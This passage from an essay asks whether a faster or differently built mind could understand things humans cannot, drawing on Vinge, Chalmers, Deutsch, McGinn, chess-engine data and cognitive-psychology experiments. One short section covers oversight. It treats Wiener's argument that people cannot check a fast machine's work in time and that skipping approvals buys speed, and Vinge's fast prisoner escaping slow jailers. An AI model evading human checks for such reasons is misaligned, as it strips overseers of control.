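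The argument assumes that nothing about the dog changes except its speed. Its memory doesn't grow, so by the third century it may have forgotten much of what it learned in the first. Vinge thinks a human mind of fixed capacity would likewise come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. The argument also assumes that the dog has a thousand years' worth of things to learn from. In an ordinary garden, it would get one year of smells and visitors spread over a thousand years of thought, and its failure might be due to boredom.

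Vinge's most important assumption is that no series of steps a dog can take, however long, leads to human insight. A dog can learn that the sight of a lead means a walk. If algebra were just a great many associations of that sort, a dog with enough time and memory could learn it. Vinge doesn't argue that algebra is anything more than this. He relies on what we already believe about dogs, and he is very probably right about them. But the long history of dogs living with people is weaker support than it seems, because each dog dies within a couple of decades and passes on little of what it has learned, so we have never observed a single dog that kept learning for a thousand years.

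Even if Vinge is right about dogs, his conclusion about people also requires that some possible mind surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's. The dog example cannot support that assumption, because there may be a threshold that people have crossed and dogs have not, above which time and patience are enough. Deutsch can accept Vinge's claim about dogs and still believe that people can understand anything that can be explained.

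### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

Vinge's distinction matters for what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes this from what he calls a speed explosion, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

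A speed explosion starts with machines that are as good as human engineers at designing processors. Suppose the speed of processors doubles with every two years of the designers' work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year of outside time, the next take six months, and so on. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

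After ten doublings, just under four years from the start, the designers run 1,024 times faster than people. They are then almost exactly the fast mind described above, and their only advantage over the original engineers is that they finish sooner. In principle, then, there could be a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse if each machine designed a cleverer successor that ran no faster.

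Chalmers also considers speed and intelligence increasing together. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming we can measure and multiply intelligence. He explicitly assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Someone who thinks speed is part of intelligence would reject that, but would still need separate words for the two processes.

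Chalmers says that the laws of physics would stop the speed from becoming infinite, but waiting for new processors to be built and tested would slow the process much sooner. Suppose this takes a tenth of the original two-year cycle, however fast the designers work. No cycle can then take less than about ten weeks, and the ten doublings take about 5.6 years instead of four. After that, the speed doubles about every ten weeks, which is still extraordinarily fast, but it never becomes infinite.

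A speed explosion might also set off an intelligence explosion, if the fast designers found a better kind of mind. Whether they would find one is the dog question applied to engineers. In 2010 Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, not building faster hardware. If that also holds above the human level, the designers' extra speed would help only as much as extra time helps people find algorithms.

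### Wiener's argument from delay

Speed matters in another way when machines act, even if they are no cleverer than the people around them. Wiener argued this in the article where he discussed Samuel's program. He wrote that machines often outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, and that people may not understand how a machine did the task until long after it has finished. He compared this with driving, where someone who knows all about walls may still hit one before they can see the danger and try to stop.

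In another of Wiener's examples, an owner sets up an automatic factory to make as many bottles as possible. He may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time but saw no reason to. Wiener compares him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

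If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than a person, someone who checks work about as fast as she could have done it herself would need 1,000 days to check what the machine does in one. A thousand people could share the checking, but each would see only a small part, so they could easily miss mistakes in how the parts fit together.

Wiener's argument is much weaker where there is a quick and reliable test, as for formal proofs, or where people can undo the results. People can also make the machine stop and wait for approval, but then Amdahl's law applies again. If the machine has to wait one hour for every nine hours' worth of human thinking it does, then $p$ is 0.9 and it works only about ten times faster than a person. Its owners would lose about 99 percent of the speed they had paid for, and a competitor who skipped the approvals would be far ahead.

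In an extreme version, Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and has "little doubt" that the prisoner would find a way to escape. For every hour that passes for the jailers, the prisoner has about 114 years to think. Vinge means this as a case of weak superhumanity, in which a mind is merely faster than ours, so he thinks speed alone could make a mind dangerous. But however long the prisoner has to think, escape is possible only if there is a way out that a human-level mind could find.

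### Faster people

Psychologists have tested whether greater speed makes people more intelligent. People who react faster in simple tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests. This might be because faster processing makes them more intelligent, or because something else about their brains causes both. One way to find out is to speed people up and test them again.

Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine given through the skin. The 47 participants took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had been given. To measure speed, the researchers had participants memorise a short list and then say whether a particular item was on it. They recorded reaction times and used electrodes to measure the delay before a brain wave called the P3.

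Nicotine shortened both reaction times ($p = .026$) and brain-wave times ($p = .010$), according to *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment. (Here $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if nicotine had no effect.) For intelligence scores, $p$ was .078, above the usual cut-off of .05, and Schubert and colleagues conclude that nicotine did not affect them. They suggest that structural properties of the brain produce both speed and intelligence.

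That conclusion is a bit too strong. A $p$ of .078 does not show that an effect is absent, and with 47 people it would be easy to miss a small one. The researchers estimated that nicotine accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in intelligence scores and 8 percent of the variation in reaction times, which are not very different. *Smoking and Raven IQ*, an earlier experiment, did find that people scored significantly higher on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, in a session in which they smoked. But the double-blind experiment is better evidence, because people know whether they are smoking, and regular smokers may do worse when they have to go without.

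Mashburn and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on mental speed and attention and concluded that attention is more fundamental in explaining why people differ in intelligence. This fits Schubert and colleagues' suggestion that speed is a sign of something else. But we can learn little from this research about a mind 1,000 times faster, because nicotine makes people only slightly faster, and someone with a thousand times as long to think about a puzzle could try approaches that a slightly quicker person would never get to.

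### Chess engines with more time

Chess engines allow a much cleaner experiment, because a programmer can change the thinking time and leave the engine exactly as it was. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 means 76 percent.

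In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the chess engine Komodo 9.3 play matches against itself, with one side given twice as much time as the other. Each match consisted of 3,000 games from 1,500 opening positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The first doubling, from a base of 10 seconds, added 144 rating points and the second added another 133, by the figures in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (2016). Later doublings add less and less. Kai Laskos, who took part in the discussion, estimated that at a rating of about 3,700 or 3,800 a further doubling would add nothing, because every game would be a draw.

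Some of this decline is due to how Elo ratings work. Strong players draw more often, and draws pull the expected score towards 50 percent. In another thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that in tests of the engine Gaviota, the gain per doubling falls much less without draws.

A newer engine shows how much extra time can improve play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program with a neural network that it can use with or without search. Without search, it plays the move its network rates highest, and its rating is 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a home computer's graphics card, the same network reaches 3,251. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1,500 and Garry Kasparov's peak at 2,851. Ratings for engines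 and people are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to conclude that a few seconds of search turn a mediocre chess player into one that no human could beat.

Time can replace a great deal of ability in chess, but each further gain takes more time than the last. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. The engine's developers also trained a smaller network to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873 points, still below the 3,114 that the large one reached with 10,000. At its current rate of improvement, the small network would need more than 20 times as many searches again to reach 3,114, and probably more still, since the gains shrink. The comparison would be closer if both networks had the same number of seconds, because each search takes less time with a smaller network.

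The arithmetic of search explains these numbers fairly well. The 2012 paper reports that looking one move further ahead adds about 200 points on average. With 30 options per move, a program running ten times as fast can look between 0.68 of a move (with no pruning) and 1.35 moves (with ideal pruning) further ahead. That should add between 135 and 270 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that, across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points, though better programming over the same period may account for some of that. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had expected 200.

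Speed is unusually useful in chess because the rules specify every legal move, so a program that keeps searching will eventually consider the right one. A mathematician who lacks the concept she needs has no list of possible concepts to search.

### More attempts and longer chains

Language models fall somewhere between these cases. A model can use extra time to write out more reasoning before it answers, or to make more attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ, because the model picks each word according to probabilities. If each attempt has the same chance $q$ of success, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

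$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose a program can check the answers, as Lean can check proofs. If the chance $q$ that a single attempt succeeds is one in a thousand, then 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If $q$ is one in a million, they give only about a 0.1 percent chance, and if $q$ is zero, extra attempts don't help.

Without a way to check answers, more attempts can even make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. Someone who asks once has a 30 percent chance of the right answer, but asking 1,000 times and taking the most common answer will almost certainly give the wrong one.

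Errors also add up over long chains of reasoning, and thinking faster does not make each step more accurate. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and every step has to be right, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. A model or a person able to notice and correct mistakes can do much better, but that ability is not a matter of speed either.

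In these terms, Vinge's claim about the dog is that $q$ is zero and stays zero however much the dog learns. If $q$ were merely tiny, a fast enough dog would succeed in the end. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart by watching the dog, because both produce a long run of failures. A thousand failures in a row would show only that $q$ is probably below about 0.3 percent.

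## Whether a slower mind could understand anything a faster one can

Repeated failure can't show whether a dog or a person would have succeeded with more time. Deutsch thinks an argument can settle the question for people, starting from the universal machines in Turing's reply to Lovelace. If brains are also universal machines, a slow mind could eventually do whatever a fast one does, but it is less clear whether it would understand what it had done.

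### What Turing proved

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes imaginary machines simple enough to prove theorems about. Each has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. The machine's next step depends only on the symbol under the head and on which of a few "states" the machine is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the rules for a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. In its first state it prints 0, moves one square to the right and switches to its second state. In that state it prints 1, moves right and switches back.

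Longer lists of rules can make a machine add, multiply or play chess. Turing discovered that a single machine can do all these jobs. His universal machine starts with another machine's rules written in code on its tape. It looks up the rule that applies, carries it out and looks up the next. Almost every modern computer follows the same basic plan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains.

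The lookups slow the universal machine only modestly. Suppose it takes 200 steps to find and carry out each rule. That number depends on the length of the list and need not grow during the job, so a job of a million steps takes 200 million. A universal machine that ran 200 times faster would finish at the same time as the original. Quantum computers are an exception. Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, says in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that they can perform certain functions far more efficiently than any ordinary algorithm. An ordinary computer can still get the same answers, but it may need exponentially longer by any known method.

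There are some questions that no machine can answer, however fast it is. Turing proved, for example, that no program can work out for every possible machine whether it will ever print a 0. A slower machine with enough memory can eventually answer any question that a faster one can.

Turing modelled his machines on human "computers", who in 1936 were people who did sums for a living by following exact rules that called for no insight. He claimed that his machines could do anything such a clerk could. More important for the dispute about slow and fast minds, a person with pencil, paper and enough time can also carry out any machine's program by rote, because each step is as simple as printing a symbol and moving along.

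### A language model worked out by hand

To produce one word-piece (a word or a fragment of one), a language model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 200 billion steps. A person doing one step a second by hand, day and night, would need about 6,300 years. An answer of 500 word-pieces would take more than three million years. Written out at 500 to a sheet, the weights would fill 200 million sheets of paper, a pile about 20 kilometres high.

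These figures are rough because they leave out some smaller calculations, and because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each word-piece. A billion people who could divide the work perfectly would finish a word-piece in 200 seconds. In practice they would repeatedly have to wait for one another, because each layer of the network depends on results from the layer before.

Still, she can do each step. If she makes no mistakes, she will get the same probabilities as the machine and can write the same answer, even if the question is in a language she can't read.

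### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has repeated it in interviews since. It has three premises.

1. A brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can.
2. People can add speed and memory, using the same technology that makes the faster mind fast.
3. A part of the world that only superhumans could explain would amount to the supernatural, and we have no good reason to believe in such a thing.

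Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that thinks as people do, would be one too. It could therefore never have an explanation that people were inherently unable to understand.

The hand calculation supports the first premise, since anyone who can follow rules can run a program. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argued that the reverse also holds. A program can in principle imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like, so he concluded that AGI must be possible, though he did not think anyone was close to building it.

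He defends the second premise in Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we cannot, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Perhaps their brains have special hardware for it. Deutsch replies that special hardware could only be more computing hardware. If somebody were born without the part of the brain responsible for love, he argues, an artificial device could work out which signals that part would have sent and which chemicals it would have adjusted, and with the device attached she could feel love.

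The third premise is Deutsch's answer to the objection that we would still fail to understand some things, however much hardware we added. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* summarises his answer by comparing knowledge we could never have to Zeus, who would control our lives while remaining unknowable. Deutsch also argues that being unable to understand one thing would limit our understanding of others. If nobody could understand relativity, nobody could fully understand why planets orbit or apples fall, or anything connected with them.

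The argument about spreading proves less than he needs. Newton's theory explained how apples fall and nearly all the motion of the planets more than two centuries before Einstein's theory. It left only small discrepancies unexplained, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century. A mind unable to form the idea of curved spacetime could have measured that drift forever without explaining it, but would still have understood a great deal.

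In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch accepts speed superintelligence, in which machines think faster than we do, but rejects any quality superintelligence whose ideas we could not follow however much time we had. In a passage from the book, quoted by a reader under a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström, Deutsch expects people to do the existing kind of thinking faster and with more working memory.

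### Running a program and finding an explanation

Turing's universality is the ability to run any program that somebody supplies, while Deutsch's is the ability to come up with explanations and make sense of them. Critics often attack Deutsch's universality by attacking Turing's, and admirers make a similar mistake when they defend it. For example, the sympathetic *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives universal explainers from the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following exact rules.

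In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch remarks that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Nobody thinks the chip can explain anything, and running it a thousand times faster would not change that. Deutsch says a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, because practically none is built in and somebody has to create the knowledge needed to write the program.

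Yet Deutsch sometimes moves directly from one kind of universality to the other. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that any universal computer can emulate any other, and that human brains can *therefore* think anything that AGIs can, given enough speed and memory. But this shows only that a brain could run an AGI's program. A person already has a program, meaning whatever makes her think as she does, and running it might never lead her to the AGI's thoughts.

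One of his own examples shows the gap. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Apes have much less memory than people, but people never use all of theirs at once. If he is right, apes already have good enough hardware, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics, so good enough hardware doesn't guarantee understanding in apes or in us. The case for people has to rest on something special about the human program, which the first two premises don't cover.

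### Finite memory and finite lives

Turing's machines have unlimited tape and time, but real computers don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Human brains and lifetimes are finite too. At one line a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need 97 years just to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

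Deutsch accepts that real computers only approximate a universal machine. He tells Walker that his own computer has limited memory and will break down one day, but that until it reaches those limits it behaves exactly as a universal machine would. He also tells Patel that he does not quite mean "any" program, because some would take longer than the age of the universe to run. If the matter available for computing turns out to be finite, that will limit every mind, not just ours.

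That is a good reply to anyone who thinks finite memory makes a brain different in kind from other computers. It's less reassuring about actual people and machines, because one finite memory can be vastly larger than another. Häggström (2022), in the discussion under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, disputes Deutsch's claim that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". He says if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

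Neither example counts against the narrower claim about understanding, since Carlsen could explain the winning moves after the game. But they show that two universal explainers can be very unequal in ways that matter. Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up machines will also speed up human thought. This assumes that add-ons for the brain will arrive about as soon as the fast machines, but so far all of the enormous gains in speed have been in computers.

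### Steps without understanding

The woman with the pencil is a harder case because after 6,300 years she has the right word-piece but, like the clerk who worked through AlphaZero's training, may not understand it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, relies on a similar point. The result about universal machines shows only that a slow mind can reproduce a fast one's answers, not that it will understand them.

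Deutsch would agree. He tells TNO that a program that beats the world chess champion couldn't write a book about how it won, because it only followed rules, whereas people work from understanding. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says people do this by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Someone who wanted to understand a machine's discovery would therefore look for the explanation behind it and would have no reason to repeat the whole computation.

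This makes the 6,300 years much less alarming, because an explanation can be far shorter than the calculation that led to it. But it also means that Turing's result adds very little to the argument. The result guarantees that the woman can repeat the calculation, but not that there is an explanation short enough for her to take in, or one that uses concepts she can form.

Another possible reply is that the understanding belongs to the woman together with her pencil and 200 million sheets. Deutsch counts tools as part of thinking. He points out that people have thought with the help of technology since they invented writing and tallying, and he expects brain add-ons to continue the trend. If a device worked as smoothly with the rest of a person's brain as the parts she was born with, there would be little reason to deny that the understanding was hers.

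A physicist who works something out on paper can look at the result, see that it is surprising and try it on a different problem. But the woman could copy a million of her sheets of paper wrongly and not notice, because the numbers connect with nothing else she knows. And if an add-on did all the thinking, attaching it to her would be like giving her a brilliant colleague, which would increase her indirect reach but not her direct reach.

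Allowing unlimited add-ons also makes the claim about people less interesting. If Deutsch is right about apes, someone could turn an ape into a creature that understands quantum mechanics, but we don't conclude from this that apes can understand it. His claim about people is important only if they can reach such understanding by their own thinking, with more speed and memory but without a new program written by somebody else.

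### A conjecture that no experiment could refute

Nobody has shown that people are universal explainers, and Deutsch does not claim otherwise. When Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch answered that it is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He defends it by arguing that every rival is a bad explanation. In his view, anyone who says that a problem is beyond us has to explain why. Otherwise, he argues, they might as well say that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is now reciting prepared lines.

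Deutsch accepts limits where someone has given a proper argument for them, as mathematicians have for statements that no method can decide. He doesn't think such limits would stop us understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function as $f(x)$, study its properties and understand the law, though their predictions would suffer.

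He is right that "perhaps we can't" is not much of an argument. But "nobody has explained why we couldn't" is not much better, because a mind with cognitive closure about some subject might be unable to explain its own limit. The successes of science are also weak evidence, because we can list what people have explained but not what nobody has been able to think of.

The argument also works only if the ability to explain things is all-or-nothing. If it comes in degrees, people might be able to explain far more than apes can, but still far less than everything. Patel argued that it does come in degrees, using the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too.

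Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, and that another cat with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He says a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself because it has no idea of briefly making matters worse to get free. He may well be right that cats do not explain anything, but that would not show that we can understand everything that any other mind capable of explanation can.

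### Do people differ only in what they know?

If all people are universal explainers, anyone without serious brain damage should be able to understand whatever the cleverest person can. Patel told Deutsch that between 21 and 24 percent of American adults in a survey scored at the lowest level of literacy, and that they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether Deutsch really believed these people could understand quantum computing.

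Deutsch said that a slower mind could understand anything a faster one can. Some people have damaged brains, but he thought that if a quarter of the population couldn't understand something, that was far too many for hardware to be the cause. People without brain damage would have to learn more than a few facts. Someone brought up to think in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of a new culture before quantum computing made sense. To illustrate why people don't learn things they could, he mentioned his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate, so they learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

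Patel wasn't convinced. He wondered why people with the same ability as everyone else would choose to score badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores from two different days. Shared genes explain this more easily than differences in what people have learned.

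Deutsch answered that a correlation doesn't reveal its cause. Perhaps twins share some feature of appearance that leads adults to treat them alike at an important age, without anyone noticing. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in the conversation with Walker, agreed that genes can influence behaviour indirectly, through a person's looks or the surroundings they choose. But he insisted that heritability is well above zero for nearly every measurable psychological trait, and that nobody should dismiss this.

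Deutsch's explanation is possible, but he would normally reject one like it, because he doesn't say what the feature is and it could account for almost any result. The Mandarin example has a similar weakness, because we can blame any failure to learn on not wanting it enough.

Even so, the twin studies do not refute him. They measure how much of the difference between people is associated with differences in their genes, which does not show that there is anything a particular person could never learn. Genes might make one person take ten times as long as another to understand quantum computing, but both could still understand it. To find a limit, researchers would have to give a highly motivated person excellent teaching and years of time, and see whether she still failed. Even if she did, a few more years or a different teacher might have been enough.

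### Altman's proposed test

Deutsch's theory also affects how we could recognise a machine that understands. Most AI tests give a system a task and check the result against a standard. Deutsch argued in 2019 that this can't work for an AGI, because an AGI has no fixed standard of success. It might be able to win at chess but decide to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game.

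Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since proposed a different kind of test, in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity (the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum mechanics) and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch accepts that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking is mainly choosing what to aim at.

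To pass Altman's test, GPT-8 would have to produce something close to the book that, as Deutsch told TNO, a chess program could never write. The test is stricter than it may sound. When Claude put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, people had written the line that stated the goal, so on Deutsch's view they did the most important part of the thinking, however hard the rest was. A judge would also have to find out whether GPT-8's story was true, since a language model can produce a fluent account of its reasons on request.

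## What would make one mind different in kind from another

Deutsch says that anyone who thinks a problem is beyond people has to explain why, and philosophers and psychologists have suggested reasons. A mind might be unable to form the concepts a subject requires, or it might learn some kinds of rule easily and never consider others. It might also be unable to hold enough related things in view at once. Any of these would be a difference in kind only if the mind could not make up for it with more time or more of the abilities it already has.

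### McGinn and Chomsky on cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn has developed the idea of cognitive closure further than anyone else. By his 1989 definition, a mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, and to the answers to other old problems such as free will and the self. He doesn't think any of this is supernatural. In his view, a true scientific theory of consciousness exists, but humans can't come up with it.

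Cognitive closure is a stronger claim than it may sound, as Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make clear in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. The obstacle has to lie in the mind. We can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in our position, so that isn't closure. The obstacle also has to be one of principle, which rules out questions that people never answer only because they run out of time, money or interest. And it has to be complete, meaning that a closed mind cannot produce the true theory at all.

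The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between problems, which people could solve but haven't, and mysteries, which they never will. For example, he says rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they have no concept of a prime number and practice doesn't give them one. Chomsky expects people to have limits too, because the brain is a biological organ, and the structure that makes an organ good at some things makes it bad at others.

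That makes it likely that we are closed to something, but it doesn't show what. For consciousness, McGinn relies heavily on how baffling the problem feels, writing that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". He also argues more specifically that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and that consciousness is not made out of parts of the brain in that way. This argument is closer to what Deutsch asks for, because it identifies a feature of human thought that might keep the answer from us. But physics is already hard to reconcile with McGinn's account of how people think. When two particles are entangled, the state of the pair does not follow from the particles' separate states, yet physicists have a precise theory of such pairs.

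The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a review that McGinn had declared the problem insoluble without looking at the concepts newer science offered. He also argued that the comparison with animals fails, because a monkey isn't baffled by electrons. It can't understand the questions about them, let alone the answers, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to be baffled by it.

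Dennett is right that we can ask questions the monkey can't, but it's less clear that being able to ask a question shows we could understand the answer. There may also be questions we can't ask, and those would trouble us no more than electrons trouble the monkey. If so, the problems that have puzzled philosophers for centuries are the wrong place to look for closure.

### Theories that nobody can picture

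Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or might have the true theory but be unable to make intuitive sense of it. Only the first is cognitive closure as McGinn defines it, but most of his evidence concerns the second.

Their main example is quantum superposition, which they describe as a particle being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture that. Physicists can still describe accurately how such particles behave using Schrödinger's equation, which gives them access to that part of the world if the theory is correct. Similarly, mathematicians handle infinity with equations while struggling to imagine infinite space. A theory can also be easy to picture but false, like Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth.

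Intuition can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that the claims that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now. Dennett thinks people can deliberately stretch their intuitions with well-chosen thought experiments.

This removes much of McGinn's evidence, but his argument about elements and laws survives, and Vlerick and Boudry mention that argument only in a footnote. They also accept that they haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything. In all their examples, somebody did find the theory, using concepts people had already formed, such as waves and complex numbers. A dog with Schrödinger's equation printed on its collar has no access to electrons, because it lacks the concepts needed to use the equation. So theories and instruments can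 take a mind well beyond what it can picture, but it needs some concepts to start with, and nobody knows whether ours are enough to reach everything else.

### What a mind is disposed to learn

The structure that helps a mind learn can also limit what it can learn. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and a learner has to work out the rule from examples. The switches have eight possible settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. After the learner has seen four of the settings, 16 rules still fit. For any setting it hasn't seen, the lamp is on under eight of those rules and off under the other eight. A learner with no preference among the rules could therefore never predict the lamp's state in a setting it hadn't seen.

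A learner might consider only rules in which a single switch controls the lamp. There are six of these (the lamp is on when the switch is up or when it is down, for each of three switches), and three well-chosen examples are enough to find the right one. On many staircases, though, flicking any switch turns the lamp on or off, so that it is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Each of the learner's six rules then gives the right answer for exactly four of the eight settings, so the learner would do no better than tossing a coin, however long it watched the lamp.

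A learner that *prefers* single-switch rules, but tries others when those fail, would eventually work out the staircase. Chomsky thinks people are like the learner with only six rules, though with a far richer list. Deutsch thinks no list confines us, because we can always guess something new and criticise it.

Rats show how selective such dispositions can be. In an experiment published in 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water, and a light and a noise came on whenever they drank. Rats that became ill afterwards avoided the sweet taste, but not the light and noise. Rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise, but not the taste. The rats could evidently detect and learn from both signals, but which one they learned to avoid depended on whether they had become ill or been shocked. This bias helps an animal that might eat poison, but it would be a serious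 handicap if noises caused nausea.

Two minds with equal memory and speed could learn very different things from the same experience. A machine whose dispositions differed from ours might quickly find some patterns that we would be very slow to consider, and miss others that are obvious to a child.

### How many related things a mind can hold in view

The staircase lamp is also hard because knowing the positions of one or two switches doesn't help you work out whether it is on. You have to consider all three together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a mind's capacity by this kind of complexity, meaning how many things it can relate to one another in a single step.

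Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, then tried to find the limit for adults. This is difficult because people usually avoid the limit by grouping things. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. Halford and three colleagues needed problems that people could not easily break up, so they chose statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others.

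*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) used the same kind of task with cakes, which could be fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 8 out of 10 and frozen chocolate cake 6, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake only 3. Freezing lowers the rating by 2 points for chocolate and 5 for carrot, so its effect is 3 points larger for carrot. This difference is a two-way interaction, and working it out takes four bars on a graph and three subtractions.

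To add icing as a variable, you need the same four bars again for plain cakes. If freezing matters only 1 point more for carrot when the cakes are plain, then icing increases that difference by 2 points. A fourth variable doubles the number of bars again. The fifth variable in this table, size, is invented.

| Variables | What the reader of the graph has to work out | Bars | Subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
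| 2 | Does freezing matter more for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones? | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Is that difference greater for iced cakes than for plain ones? | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Is that increase greater for rich cakes than for low-fat ones? | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | Is *that* increase greater for large cakes than for small ones? | 32 | 31 |

Halford's team showed bar graphs to 30 academics who were used to reading such data and asked them to complete descriptions of the graphs. The problems involved two to five variables. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, according to the abstract of *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), and with five variables people did no better than chance. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

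Du and Sun's results suggest a more gradual decline. They gave 86 students some training and then tested them with up to four variables. By their counts, the students got about 84 percent of the three-way questions and 72 percent of the four-way questions right, far more than they would have by guessing among four options. The students also did better on problems that combined two three-way interactions (again 84 percent) than on a single four-way interaction. Two three-way graphs have 16 bars in total, as many as one four-way graph, so the number of bars can't fully explain the difficulty.

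Memory experiments also support this. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They still remembered the words but had lost the links between words and their places, and following a complicated system depends on links like these.

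Grouping gets around the limit but hides how the grouped quantities relate. Speed, for example, is a relation between three quantities, since it equals distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as one position on a dial. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that someone who knows only the pointer's position can't work out how the speed would change if the journey took longer. To work that out, she has to hold all three quantities in mind again.

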